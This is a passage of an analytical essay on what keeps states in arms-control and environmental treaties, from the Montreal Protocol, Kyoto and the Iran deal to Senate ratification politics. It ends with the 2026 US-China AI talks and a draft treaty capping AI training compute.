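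Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the Multilateral Fund by July 2007, according to Barrett. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the Fund had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries by June 2026. Its three-year budgets, which it lists separately, rose from $160 million for 1991–93 to $510 million for 1994–96, then stayed between $450 million and $573 million until 2023. Governments therefore kept paying for three decades, most of that time long after the ozone hole had stopped making headlines, although inflation roughly halved what the money could buy.

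The $965 million budget for 2024–26 is less of a revival than it appears. UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that about $429 million of it came from the previous period and that new contributions were $175.2 million a year, or some $526 million in all. The treaty's experts put the need for 2027–29 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). If that figure is right, the payments are falling well behind what developing countries need to meet their limits.

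### Kyoto, which had no comparable penalty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 percent on average over 2008–12. It had no ban on trade with non-members. The United States signed it but announced in 2001 that it would not ratify, and the treaty imposed no penalty on it for staying out.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a party that missed its emissions target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent. If it emitted 100 tonnes too much, it would owe a further cut of 130 tonnes. Barrett points out that the country could escape this by insisting on a generous next target, since that target also needed its consent. It could also miss that target and carry the debt forward again. The penalty wasn't legally binding either, because the parties never adopted the amendment this required.

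The other parties could suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits, but Barrett doubted they would, because suspension would change the price of permits for everyone and hurt some countries that had complied. He contrasted this with a dispute at the World Trade Organization, where the injured country does the punishing. After the United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to take effect.

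Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol showed how little the treaty's penalty mattered. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30 percent above its target. It gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, before anyone could hold it to account for the commitment period. Its government said that leaving saved about C$14 billion in foreign permits. The countries that stayed all met their targets on paper, nine of them by buying permits or credits. Many of the spare permits existed only because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed, so this compliance is little evidence that the treaty made countries cut emissions more than they would have anyway.

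The Kyoto Protocol's Adaptation Fund, which helps countries cope with a changing climate, has outlasted the protocol's emissions targets. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that governments agreed in November 2026 to transfer the fund to the Paris Agreement.

### Whether cheap substitutes explain the difference

Barrett accepts that ozone was the easier problem. Replacing CFCs cost fairly little, every country stood to suffer from skin cancer, and the firms that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that for some influential states the benefits justified acting alone. In the game, those states' private benefits exceeded their costs, so they would have complied without any link.

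The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, which campaigns for action on such gases, puts the cost of phasing them out through the Multilateral Fund at less than $0.10 a tonne in *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). That figure counts the whole cost as climate spending and none of it as spending to protect the ozone layer. It leaves out what rich countries and private firms spent at home, but even a figure many times higher would be low.

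Cheap substitutes probably explain more of the Protocol's success than the trade ban does, but the ban still mattered. Firms invested in substitutes partly because the treaty created a market for them, and some Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11, which shows that it was still cheaper for some users.

The two explanations also depend on each other. If compliance in the game reduced a member's payoff by 25 instead of 10, the member would lose a net 23 by staying and only 19 by leaving, so the same trade ban could not keep it in the treaty. Linkage can make up for a modest gap between what a state gives up through restraint and what it gains, but the gap is much wider for carbon in 1997 or for a weapon that a government thinks it needs to survive.

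### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and promised to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15 years. The time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed the first steps, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their main nuclear sanctions.

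The deal contained a snapback clause. If a participant complained to the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return on their own.

Nothing similar protected Iran if the other side broke the deal. On 8 May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The renewed American sanctions also threatened foreign companies, and most large European firms left Iran even though their governments still backed the deal. Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying. It waited a year and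 then exceeded the limits step by step. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far from the 90 percent used in weapons.

The link gave Iran a reason to stay in the deal but gave the United States very little reason to do so. Iran wanted to sell oil and use foreign banks. The United States kept most of its own trade embargo, so few American firms lost much when the deal ended, apart from Boeing, which had an order for 80 aircraft. When a president decided that pressure on Iran was worth more than its nuclear restraint, he had no other benefit at stake.

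The snapback of sanctions was also less automatic than it looked, because a government still had to trigger it. Britain, France and Germany opened a formal dispute in January 2020 but did not trigger the snapback for more than five years. Iran had threatened to leave the NPT if they did. The three countries had to decide before 18 October 2025, when their right to restore the sanctions was due to expire.

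In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran restricted inspections. By then Iran had accumulated an estimated 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. On 28 August the three European governments started the 30-day process, offering to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They judged Iran's response inadequate. Russia and China failed to win a postponement in the Council, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

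The clause had prevented a veto, as its drafters intended, but it did not restore the limits. American sanctions had already cut Iran off from most Western trade, and Russia and China refused to recognise the UN sanctions. In November Iran abandoned an inspection arrangement it had made two months earlier. The Europeans had also used up their main threat. Iran came under attack again in February 2026, and that spring its dispute with the United States caused the NPT review conference to fail.

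### Inspections and the war in Ukraine

Governments can also create links that a treaty's drafters did not intend. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from returning under New START, saying that Western sanctions over Ukraine prevented its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. It later broadened the complaint to American support for Ukraine and rejected an American proposal to discuss nuclear arms separately from the war. Russia may have thought it would lose less from a halt to inspections, since the United States publishes more about its own forces and so relies more on inspections than Russia does.

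Rivals have kept arms control separate from other disputes before. In May 1972 Richard Nixon had North Vietnam's harbours mined while Soviet ships were using them. The Soviet leaders still received him in Moscow two weeks later and signed the ABM Treaty. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to set aside SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, but both sides kept broadly to its limits until 1986. They apparently valued those limits more than anything they could gain by threatening them, whereas by 2022 Russia no longer valued such limits that highly.

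### What leaving one treaty costs in others

If leaving a treaty makes other governments less willing to deal with a state, that prospect may keep it in, even if nothing in the treaty penalizes leaving. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, looked for this effect in 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2010. He examined 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that continued without it. For each, he compared the remaining members with similar countries outside the treaty, counting how many agreements each group ratified that the departing state had already joined.

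Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer such agreements relative to the outsiders. For an average treaty with about 25 members, that means roughly 339 ratifications instead of 368. The outsiders' behaviour didn't change. Schmidt concludes that exit mainly damages relations with the remaining members. If leaving gave a state a general reputation for unreliability, outsiders should have become wary too, since withdrawals are public.

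Reactions to the American exit from the Iran deal fit this pattern. The remaining participants protested, and Iran's president said mutual trust was gone. Australia's prime minister, whose country was not a participant, regretted the decision but said Trump had promised it.

In Schmidt's data, leaving an economic or security treaty also reduced cooperation on other subjects. The effect was weaker for treaties on human rights or the environment, and stronger when a major power left or the treaty had at least 20 members. Only nine of the exits were from security treaties, so the evidence on arms control is limited. Schmidt therefore looked closely at France's 1966 departure from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces. American and West German officials wanted to punish France, but by 1972 its partners were again joining treaties with it at the old rate.

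Existing quarrels could explain some of the decline, though Schmidt found little sign of a decline before the exits. A larger problem for a drafter is that an 8 percent loss of future agreements seems too small to stop a government that badly wants a weapon. A government that prefers fewer treaties might not see it as a loss.

### Choosing a link

A drafter should choose links that are automatic, valuable to both sides and hard for an unrelated quarrel to break. An automatic penalty takes effect when someone other than the parties, such as an inspector, establishes the relevant fact. It should not require a new vote or a complaint that governments are afraid to make, and it has to apply to the strongest party too. To check whether a link is valuable to both sides, the drafter can ask what each party would immediately lose by leaving if nobody believed in the danger any more. If one of them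 would lose nothing, the treaty depends on that government staying alarmed.

The third condition often conflicts with the second, because the benefits that give a state the strongest reason to comply are also the most useful for pressuring it on other issues. Drafters can reduce the conflict by ensuring that no single government controls the benefit. They can give recipients half the votes over the money, as the Multilateral Fund does, arrange for several countries to supply the same technology, or collect deposits in advance. These measures make the benefit harder to withhold for unrelated reasons, though a donor can still refuse to pay the next instalment.

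## Building support at home that survives a change of government

Benefits from abroad keep a state in a treaty only if someone in its government cares about losing them, and a new government that campaigned against the treaty may not. A domestic constituency is a group inside a country, such as an industry, agency or movement, that gains from a treaty and defends it. In the model of staying and leaving, such groups raise $C$, the cost of leaving.

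### Votes and information

*Why Comply?* (Dai 2005) sets out the main argument. An international agreement makes some people in a country better off and others worse off. Whether the government complies depends on how many votes each group can move and how much each group knows about what the government is doing. *Compliance mechanisms* (Dai 2007) points out that governments often do nothing with evidence that another state has broken its promises. Pressure at home can explain why many states comply anyway, and why members of the same agreement comply to different degrees.

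An invented example shows why information matters. Suppose 6 percent of voters would change their vote over polluted air, while 3 percent depend on power stations that would have to pay for cleaner chimneys. The second group knows exactly what compliance would cost it. If only a third of the first group knows that the government is missing its target, it can move 2 percent of the vote, and the government wins more votes by breaking the treaty. If a published report doubles the share who know, the first group can move 4 percent, and the government wins more votes by complying, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

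Dai illustrated the argument with Europe's agreements on acid rain. In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol promising to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent by 1993. West Germany had resisted such limits until the early 1980s, when reports of dying forests alarmed its voters and the Greens won seats in parliament. Britain refused to sign. Much of its sulphur blew towards Scandinavia, and the people it harmed there could not vote in British elections.

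People who lose from a treaty can organise too. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) describes a model by Stephen Chaudoin in which an international body announces a violation, and supporters and opponents of compliance then decide how hard to fight. The announcement matters most when the two sides are about equally strong, since strong supporters don't need the help and weak ones lose anyway. The post's example is Kenya, where the International Criminal Court had charged two politicians from opposite sides of the violence that followed the 2007 election. The charges gave them a reason to unite, and they won the presidency together in 2013. They seem to have lost votes mainly in regions where their support had been moderate.

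In the comments on the post, a reader objected that a treaty's opponents are usually well organised already, so its supporters have more room to grow. The author replied that people don't fight their hardest for a rule that no one is challenging. Both points seem right, which suggests that supporters help most if they organise before the treaty starts to hurt anyone.

### How a treaty can create supporters

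Drafters can't choose a country's voters, but they can require or encourage several things that give people a stake in the limits:

- *Implementing laws.* The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make the banned activities a crime. In 1990 the US Congress wrote limits on ozone-depleting chemicals into the Clean Air Act, so a president who left the Montreal Protocol would still need Congress to make CFCs legal again.
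- *Dedicated agencies.* The same convention requires each party to set up or name a national authority to deal with the inspectorate. Its officials have a professional interest in the treaty and a seat in meetings where others may want to ignore it.
- *Funded programmes.* Money for destruction, monitoring or research creates jobs in particular districts, whose representatives then defend the budget.
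- *Reporting duties.* Reports give supporters evidence to use. Ma (2025), in *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, argues that reporting on labour rights does more for compliance if third parties can take part, because they can contradict a government's account of itself.
- *Markets for substitutes.* A firm that has built a factory for the permitted product loses money if the banned one returns.

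A later government can undo some of these sources of support more easily than others. A president can appoint an agency head who dislikes the agency's work, but repealing a law takes a majority in the legislature, and a factory remains in place after the government changes.

### Firms with something to sell

In the 1980s the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1980, when further American limits seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits, saying that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American limits alone would have shifted sales to foreign rivals, whereas an international treaty would bind those rivals too. In March 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont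 promised to stop making CFCs.

Industry support has since helped the ozone limits survive several changes of government. In December 2020 Donald Trump signed a law requiring cuts in HFCs, which replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but warm the climate. The firms that made HFCs had newer products to sell and had lobbied for the law. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27. When Trump withdrew from many international bodies in January 2026, he stayed in the ozone treaty, although his officials had proposed relaxing some domestic deadlines for HFCs.

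These firms acted out of commercial interest rather than environmentalism, and drafters can't count on finding such firms for every danger. DuPont began to support limits when it expected them anyway and could profit from them. A treaty can encourage firms to make that change sooner by announcing limits years ahead, but only if a substitute is available or nearly ready.

American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their trade association advised the negotiators and helped to test inspection methods in working plants. The companies didn't want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also feared the convention's restrictions on trade with countries outside it, which the association estimated could cost them $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't join. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days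 before it entered into force.

American drug companies, by contrast, opposed routine inspections under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. They had more secrets to lose and no comparable trade at risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which would have hurt the American chemical industry. Without that industry's lobbyists, the trade penalty would have carried less weight in Washington.

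### The laboratories and the end of testing

The American nuclear weapons laboratories had opposed a complete test ban for decades. Their scientists used tests to design weapons and to check that old ones still worked. The United States held its last explosive test in September 1992, and from 1993 Congress and President Clinton built up a "stockpile stewardship" programme to replace testing. It pays for supercomputers, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and large machines such as the laser at Livermore in California. Each year the laboratory directors report on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable without tests.

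When Clinton backed a complete test ban in August 1995, he made this programme one of his conditions. It initially cost roughly $4.5 billion a year. It gave the laboratories a new purpose and their scientists interesting work, so a halt to testing no longer threatened their future.

The programme did not fully win over the laboratory directors, who told senators in October 1999 that it was promising but could not yet guarantee the weapons indefinitely. Their testimony helped opponents defeat the test-ban treaty. Pete Domenici, a Republican senator from New Mexico, where two of the laboratories are, defended their funding for years and still voted against the treaty. Supporters won through funding will defend a treaty only as long as doing so also protects the funding.

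The moratorium has nevertheless survived five presidents. When Trump called for new tests in October 2025, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department runs the laboratories, said within days that these would not involve nuclear explosions. The stockpile stewardship programme is only part of the reason the moratorium has lasted. The United States had carried out more tests than any other country, so it gained more than others from a world in which everyone stopped. The concessions that made the moratorium acceptable at home also reduced how much it restrained the United States. Clinton's conditions included keeping the ability to resume testing, which shortens the time the country would need to do so, and critics objected that the new machines would help the laboratories design new weapons.

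### An agency that did not survive

In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to give arms control a full-time advocate in Washington, separate from the diplomats and the military. It helped negotiate the NPT and the first agreements on long-range missiles. But it had only a few hundred staff and no factories to bring jobs to congressional districts. After senators attacked the 1972 agreements as too generous to the Soviet Union, the Nixon administration cut the agency's budget by about a third and replaced most of its senior officials. Ronald Reagan later chose directors who were sceptical of earlier agreements.

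Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In April 1997, days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Clinton administration agreed to merge the agency into the State Department. Observers widely linked this concession to Helms's willingness to let the vote go ahead. In effect, the president gave up a permanent agency that supported arms control to get a single treaty approved. The agency closed on 1 April 1999.

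Six months later the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty. The agency would probably not have changed the outcome, because almost no Republicans voted for the treaty. But the agency's history suggests that an office that serves at the president's discretion is a poor defence against a hostile president. The laboratories were much harder to close because they had thousands of employees and the support of senators from both parties.

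### Senate approval and the life of an agreement

A treaty's drafters might also hope that a difficult ratification will make the commitment last, because so many politicians will have publicly supported it. The United States offers a rare chance to study this because it can make binding agreements in more than one way. A president can seek approval from two-thirds of the Senate for what American law calls a treaty, or make an executive agreement, which usually rests on a law Congress has already passed and sometimes on the president's own powers. Both are equally binding under international law.

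Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared the two forms using 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012, of which only 5 percent were treaties. He applied hazard analysis, with controls for subject, partner country, president and support in the Senate. For a typical agreement made in 1982, his model gives a 50 percent chance that an executive agreement had broken down by 2012, against 15 percent for a treaty. These are estimates for a defence agreement with Mexico under Reagan, the most common values in his data, and not a count of actual failures. In hazard terms, since

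$$\frac{\ln 0.85}{\ln 0.50} \approx 0.23$$

the treaty's risk of ending in a given year was a little under a quarter of the executive agreement's.

Nyarko reads this as evidence of signalling. Finding 67 votes in the Senate takes time and favours, so a president who doesn't expect to keep a promise will choose an easier form of agreement. Foreign governments can then tell serious promises from casual ones. If that is right, treaties should have their largest advantage when a president has little support in the Senate. The estimates are consistent with this, with a $\beta$ of −1.32 when support was low and −1.17 when it was high, but the difference is small and he calls the evidence preliminary.

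Koremenos replied that he had left out the most important influence, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Under many of the executive agreements in his data, the United States sold surplus crops to poorer countries on terms that soon went out of date. It made four such agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, each with different goods and quantities. All four included cotton, but only some included tobacco or tallow. As with coffee, the cooperation outlasted each agreement. Among the 76 agreements in her own sample that included the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to cover unpredictable subjects and to have an end date.

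Nyarko has a partial answer, because governments may choose a short term when they don't trust each other. But neither his data nor hers shows how often that happens. In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, Swaine (2019) added that the official list Nyarko used does not record why an agreement ended. If another country abandoned an agreement, or a better one replaced it, its ending is weak evidence of whether American promises are reliable. Agreements that everyone ignores can also stay on the list for decades.

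Swaine also doubted that presidents are as free to choose an agreement's form as the signalling argument requires. Senators, not the Soviet or Russian governments, insisted on treaty form for SALT II in 1979 and for the warhead agreement of 2002. If senators demand a vote on the agreements they expect to matter for a long time, that selection could explain both why those agreements are treaties and why they last.

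The exchange did not overturn the findings that Senate-approved agreements stay in force longer and that subject matter and partisan numbers do not explain the whole gap. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain among agreements with the same planned duration. Nyarko also did not measure compliance, so a drafter can learn little about restraint from the result.

Large Senate majorities have not stopped later presidents from leaving arms treaties. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty 88 to 2 and the INF Treaty 93 to 5 (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018, *The Ratification Premium*), but George W. Bush left the first and Trump left the second without asking the Senate. Some American lawyers think a president would find it harder to withdraw unilaterally from an executive agreement approved by both houses of Congress than from a treaty. For this purpose, that would reverse Nyarko's ranking,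 which places treaties above executive agreements.

### What ratification costs

Kreps and colleagues ask why a hawk, a leader who puts a high value on military strength, gets arms treaties through the Senate more easily than a dove. In their model, the president knows whether the rival can be trusted, but most senators do not. Each politician values a given level of military effort at

$$U = (1 - m_D) + g\,\frac{m_D}{m_D + m_F}$$

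where $m_D$ is the share of resources their own country spends on its military, $m_F$ is the rival's share, and $g$ is how much the politician cares about relative strength. The first part is what remains for other uses, and the second is the advantage that strength brings.

The table applies this formula to invented values. Both countries start at 0.2, and the proposed treaty would cut both to 0.1.

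| Politician | No treaty | Both sides cut | Rival cheats and stays at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove ($g$ = 0.45) | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |
| Undecided senator ($g$ = 0.80) | 1.200 | 1.300 | 1.167 |
| Hawk ($g$ = 1.25) | 1.425 | 1.525 | 1.317 |

A hawk, a dove and an undecided senator all prefer the treaty if the rival keeps it. But the dove prefers it even if the rival cheats, because the dove wanted to spend less anyway. The undecided senator therefore learns nothing from a dove's assurance that the treaty is safe. A hawk would lose from a bad treaty, so the senator can treat a hawk's signature as evidence that the treaty is safe.

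A dovish president can gain this credibility through the endorsement of a senator who knows the subject and is more hawkish than most colleagues. That senator usually wants something in return, normally more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this extra concession the ratification premium. The endorsement remains believable even though everyone knows about the concession, because the senator would have demanded far more to support a dangerous treaty.

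To win Senate support for New START in 2010, the Obama administration promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the leading Republican specialist, bargained for much of this money and then voted no. Lamar Alexander and Bob Corker of Tennessee, where the money was meant to replace a uranium plant, voted yes. The treaty passed by 71 votes to 26, with only 32 percent of the voting Republicans in favour. Jimmy Carter had come close to a similar bargain over SALT II, offering higher defence spending, before a series of crises with the Soviet Union made the necessary concessions too great.

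The practice of offering military concessions to win support for a treaty goes back at least to the test ban of 1963. To win over the military chiefs, John F. Kennedy promised an active programme of underground tests, well-funded laboratories and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere. Those promises help to explain why the treaty did so little to slow weapons development. Such concessions reduce how much a treaty restrains, and they also build political support for the weapons it doesn't limit.

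Ordinary voters play little part in these bargains. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from just before the New START vote in which most Americans supported the treaty, though 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. In Dai's terms, the public had votes but lacked information, so specialists and their constituents set the terms of the bargain.

Having a hawkish president sign a treaty helps at the start but may not help later. Richard Nixon signed the ABM Treaty and Ronald Reagan the INF Treaty, and later Republican presidents withdrew from both. Political polarisation also increases the concessions that presidents, chiefly Democrats, must make to win Senate approval, which tempts them to bypass the Senate.

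### The withdrawals from Paris

The Paris Agreement's negotiators wanted the United States to join but knew that the Senate would never approve new binding emission targets. They let each country choose its own target and did not legally require countries to meet it. In the last hours of the talks in December 2015, American diplomats noticed the word "shall" in a sentence on economy-wide emission cuts by rich countries, and had it changed to "should". This allowed Barack Obama to join the agreement without the Senate's approval, but it also meant that later presidents could leave without it.

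| Agreement | How the United States joined | Notice of withdrawal | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, first time | Obama accepted it in September 2016, without a Senate vote | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, second time | Joe Biden accepted it again on 20 January 2021 | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| UN climate convention of 1992 | The Senate approved it in October 1992 | 27 February 2026 | Due on 27 February 2027 |

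The last two pairs of dates come from the official notices to the other parties, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) and *United States of America* (2026). According to Schonhardt's *So long, Paris* (2026), the United States is the only country to have quit the Paris Agreement twice.

The third withdrawal matters more than the second because only parties to the 1992 convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. A future president will have to rejoin the convention before he or she can rejoin the Paris Agreement, as Biden did on his first day. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still be enough or the president would need 67 new votes. The convention had everything Nyarko argues for, including Senate approval and more than thirty years in force, but a president still gave notice of withdrawal without consulting the Senate.

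Biden had also tried to build a constituency for emission cuts. In 2022 Congress passed large tax credits for clean energy, and much of the resulting investment went to districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans publicly defended the credits. That July, nearly all of them voted for a law that ended the credits for electric cars within three months and cut short those for wind and solar power. Support for nuclear power and batteries fared better. Three years may have been too short for the new factories to outweigh party loyalty, and many of the factories were still only planned. By comparison, the beneficiaries of the ozone limits had been earning money from substitutes for decades.

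### The advocates of missile defence

Opponents of a treaty can build a constituency with the same tools. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences but allowed research on them. After Reagan launched a large research programme in 1983, missile defence gained its own Pentagon organisation, billions of dollars a year in funding and contractors in many states. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld said that hostile countries might build long-range missiles with little warning. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan.

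In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 to make it official policy to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed, and Clinton signed the resulting law that July. By then the arms control agency had closed. Missile defence had an agency, contracts and a law behind it, while the ABM Treaty mainly benefited people who would never know it had spared them an arms race. When Bush gave notice of withdrawal in 2001, it did him little political harm at home.

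The treaty probably had to allow research, since nobody could have verified a ban on it. But this let the forbidden project employ more people every year while the treaty's supporters retired. A drafter who has to leave such a gap could require the parties to report their spending on the permitted work, so that the treaty's defenders can see the opposition growing.

### States without competitive elections

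Dai's argument depends on groups that can punish a government at the polls, but elections can also reward a violation. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, also links democracy to compliance through electoral competition, and uses this to explain why some democracies comply more than others. Governments elected from single-member districts broke world trade rules more often than those elected by proportional representation, presumably because favours to a local industry win more votes in single-member districts. Dai (2006), in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*, argues that whether democracy helps compliance depends on competing groups' interests and political weight.

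Where elections don't decide who rules, the groups that matter are mostly inside the state: ministries, state companies, the armed forces and research institutes. They compete for money and for the leader's attention. China's environment officials had run projects with money from the Multilateral Fund since the 1990s, so they had a programme and a reputation to protect. This may be one reason they acted so quickly when scientists traced CFC-11 to Chinese factories. But Biopreparat was also a state organisation, and its budgets and careers depended on violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

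Soviet scientists sometimes argued for restraint. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov supported a halt to nuclear tests, and in 1986 he helped American scientists set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. He could do this because Mikhail Gorbachev listened to him. A mass movement against the site appeared only in February 1989, as Soviet politics was opening up, and the last test there took place that October. Both cases suggest that supporters of restraint in a state like the Soviet Union need either a sympathetic ruler or some political freedom.

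Without those, a ruler who reverses a commitment faces few consequences at home. In October 2023 Vladimir Putin suggested that Russia could revoke its ratification of the test-ban treaty, and the lower house of parliament approved this within two weeks with no votes against. The same concentration of power means fewer changes of government. A Chinese or Russian negotiator can point out that American policy on the Paris Agreement reversed three times in less than nine years, while their own leaders stayed in office.

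## What the drafts and talks on AI provide for

No binding international limit on AI development appears to exist as of early December 2026. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading systems, have begun to discuss the dangers, and researchers outside government have drafted much stricter agreements. The talks have few of the features that help restraint last, while the drafts have most of them but presuppose more alarm than either government has shown.

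### Where the talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the first round had taken place within the two countries' existing trade talks, under US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng.

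On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

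The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

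Trump has ruled out anything stronger for now. He said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's name for AI, though he also said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful". The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, but neither government seems to have published a result. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, will meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026). That summit is unlikely to produce a limit either, because the United States has hollowed out its agenda, according to unnamed sources cited in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026).

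Almost the only feature here that would help restraint last is the expectation of another meeting. Holding the AI dialogue inside the trade talks serves some of the purpose of a secretariat, because trade officials will go on meeting whether or not anyone is worried about AI. But a quarrel over tariffs could now halt the AI talks as well. Either government can stop using the alert channel without notice, and no independent staff would record that it had. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963 outlasted the Cold War, so such a channel can survive for decades, but it never limited any weapons.

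The understanding on military AI may also be shallow, since probably neither army wants software to start a major operation alone, just as no government much wanted nuclear weapons on the seabed. The promise might constrain them more on drones that choose their own targets, but its wording on them is too vague to tell. Fortna found that vague ceasefires fail sooner than specific ones, and this understanding could easily fail early too.

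### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed draft of a binding limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people. For legal purposes, it defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

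The draft's main tool is a compute limit, which caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Training sets a model's internal numbers from data, and the size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ | Report beforehand, approved techniques only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
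| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| Further training, above $10^{23}$, of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, so the ceiling would have stopped companies from repeating training runs they had already completed. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Without that ban, Scher and colleagues argue, the computing power needed for a given capability would keep falling by a factor of about three each year, and eventually a home computer could be enough to train a dangerous model.

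**Duration.** The draft sets no end date. It is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Its drafters suggest conditions for lifting the limits, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. The drafters leave the details open.

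**Withdrawal.** A departing state would go through a twelve-month exit procedure, during which it would have to surrender or disable its AI infrastructure. Most arms treaties let a party spend its notice period preparing to build the forbidden weapon. Under this procedure, the state would end the year without working chips and so would have no head start.

But a government that left in order to build superintelligence would probably refuse to hand over its chips, and the clause's effect would then depend on how the other parties responded. The clause also makes joining nearly irreversible for a country with a large AI industry. Some governments might therefore refuse to sign. Others might sign and later cheat, if they expected to lose less by cheating than by leaving.

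**The governing body.** An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and adopt the budget. It could act only if its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, with divisions for tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and controlling research. Its director-general would serve four years, renewable once, and the Council could dismiss him or her at any time.

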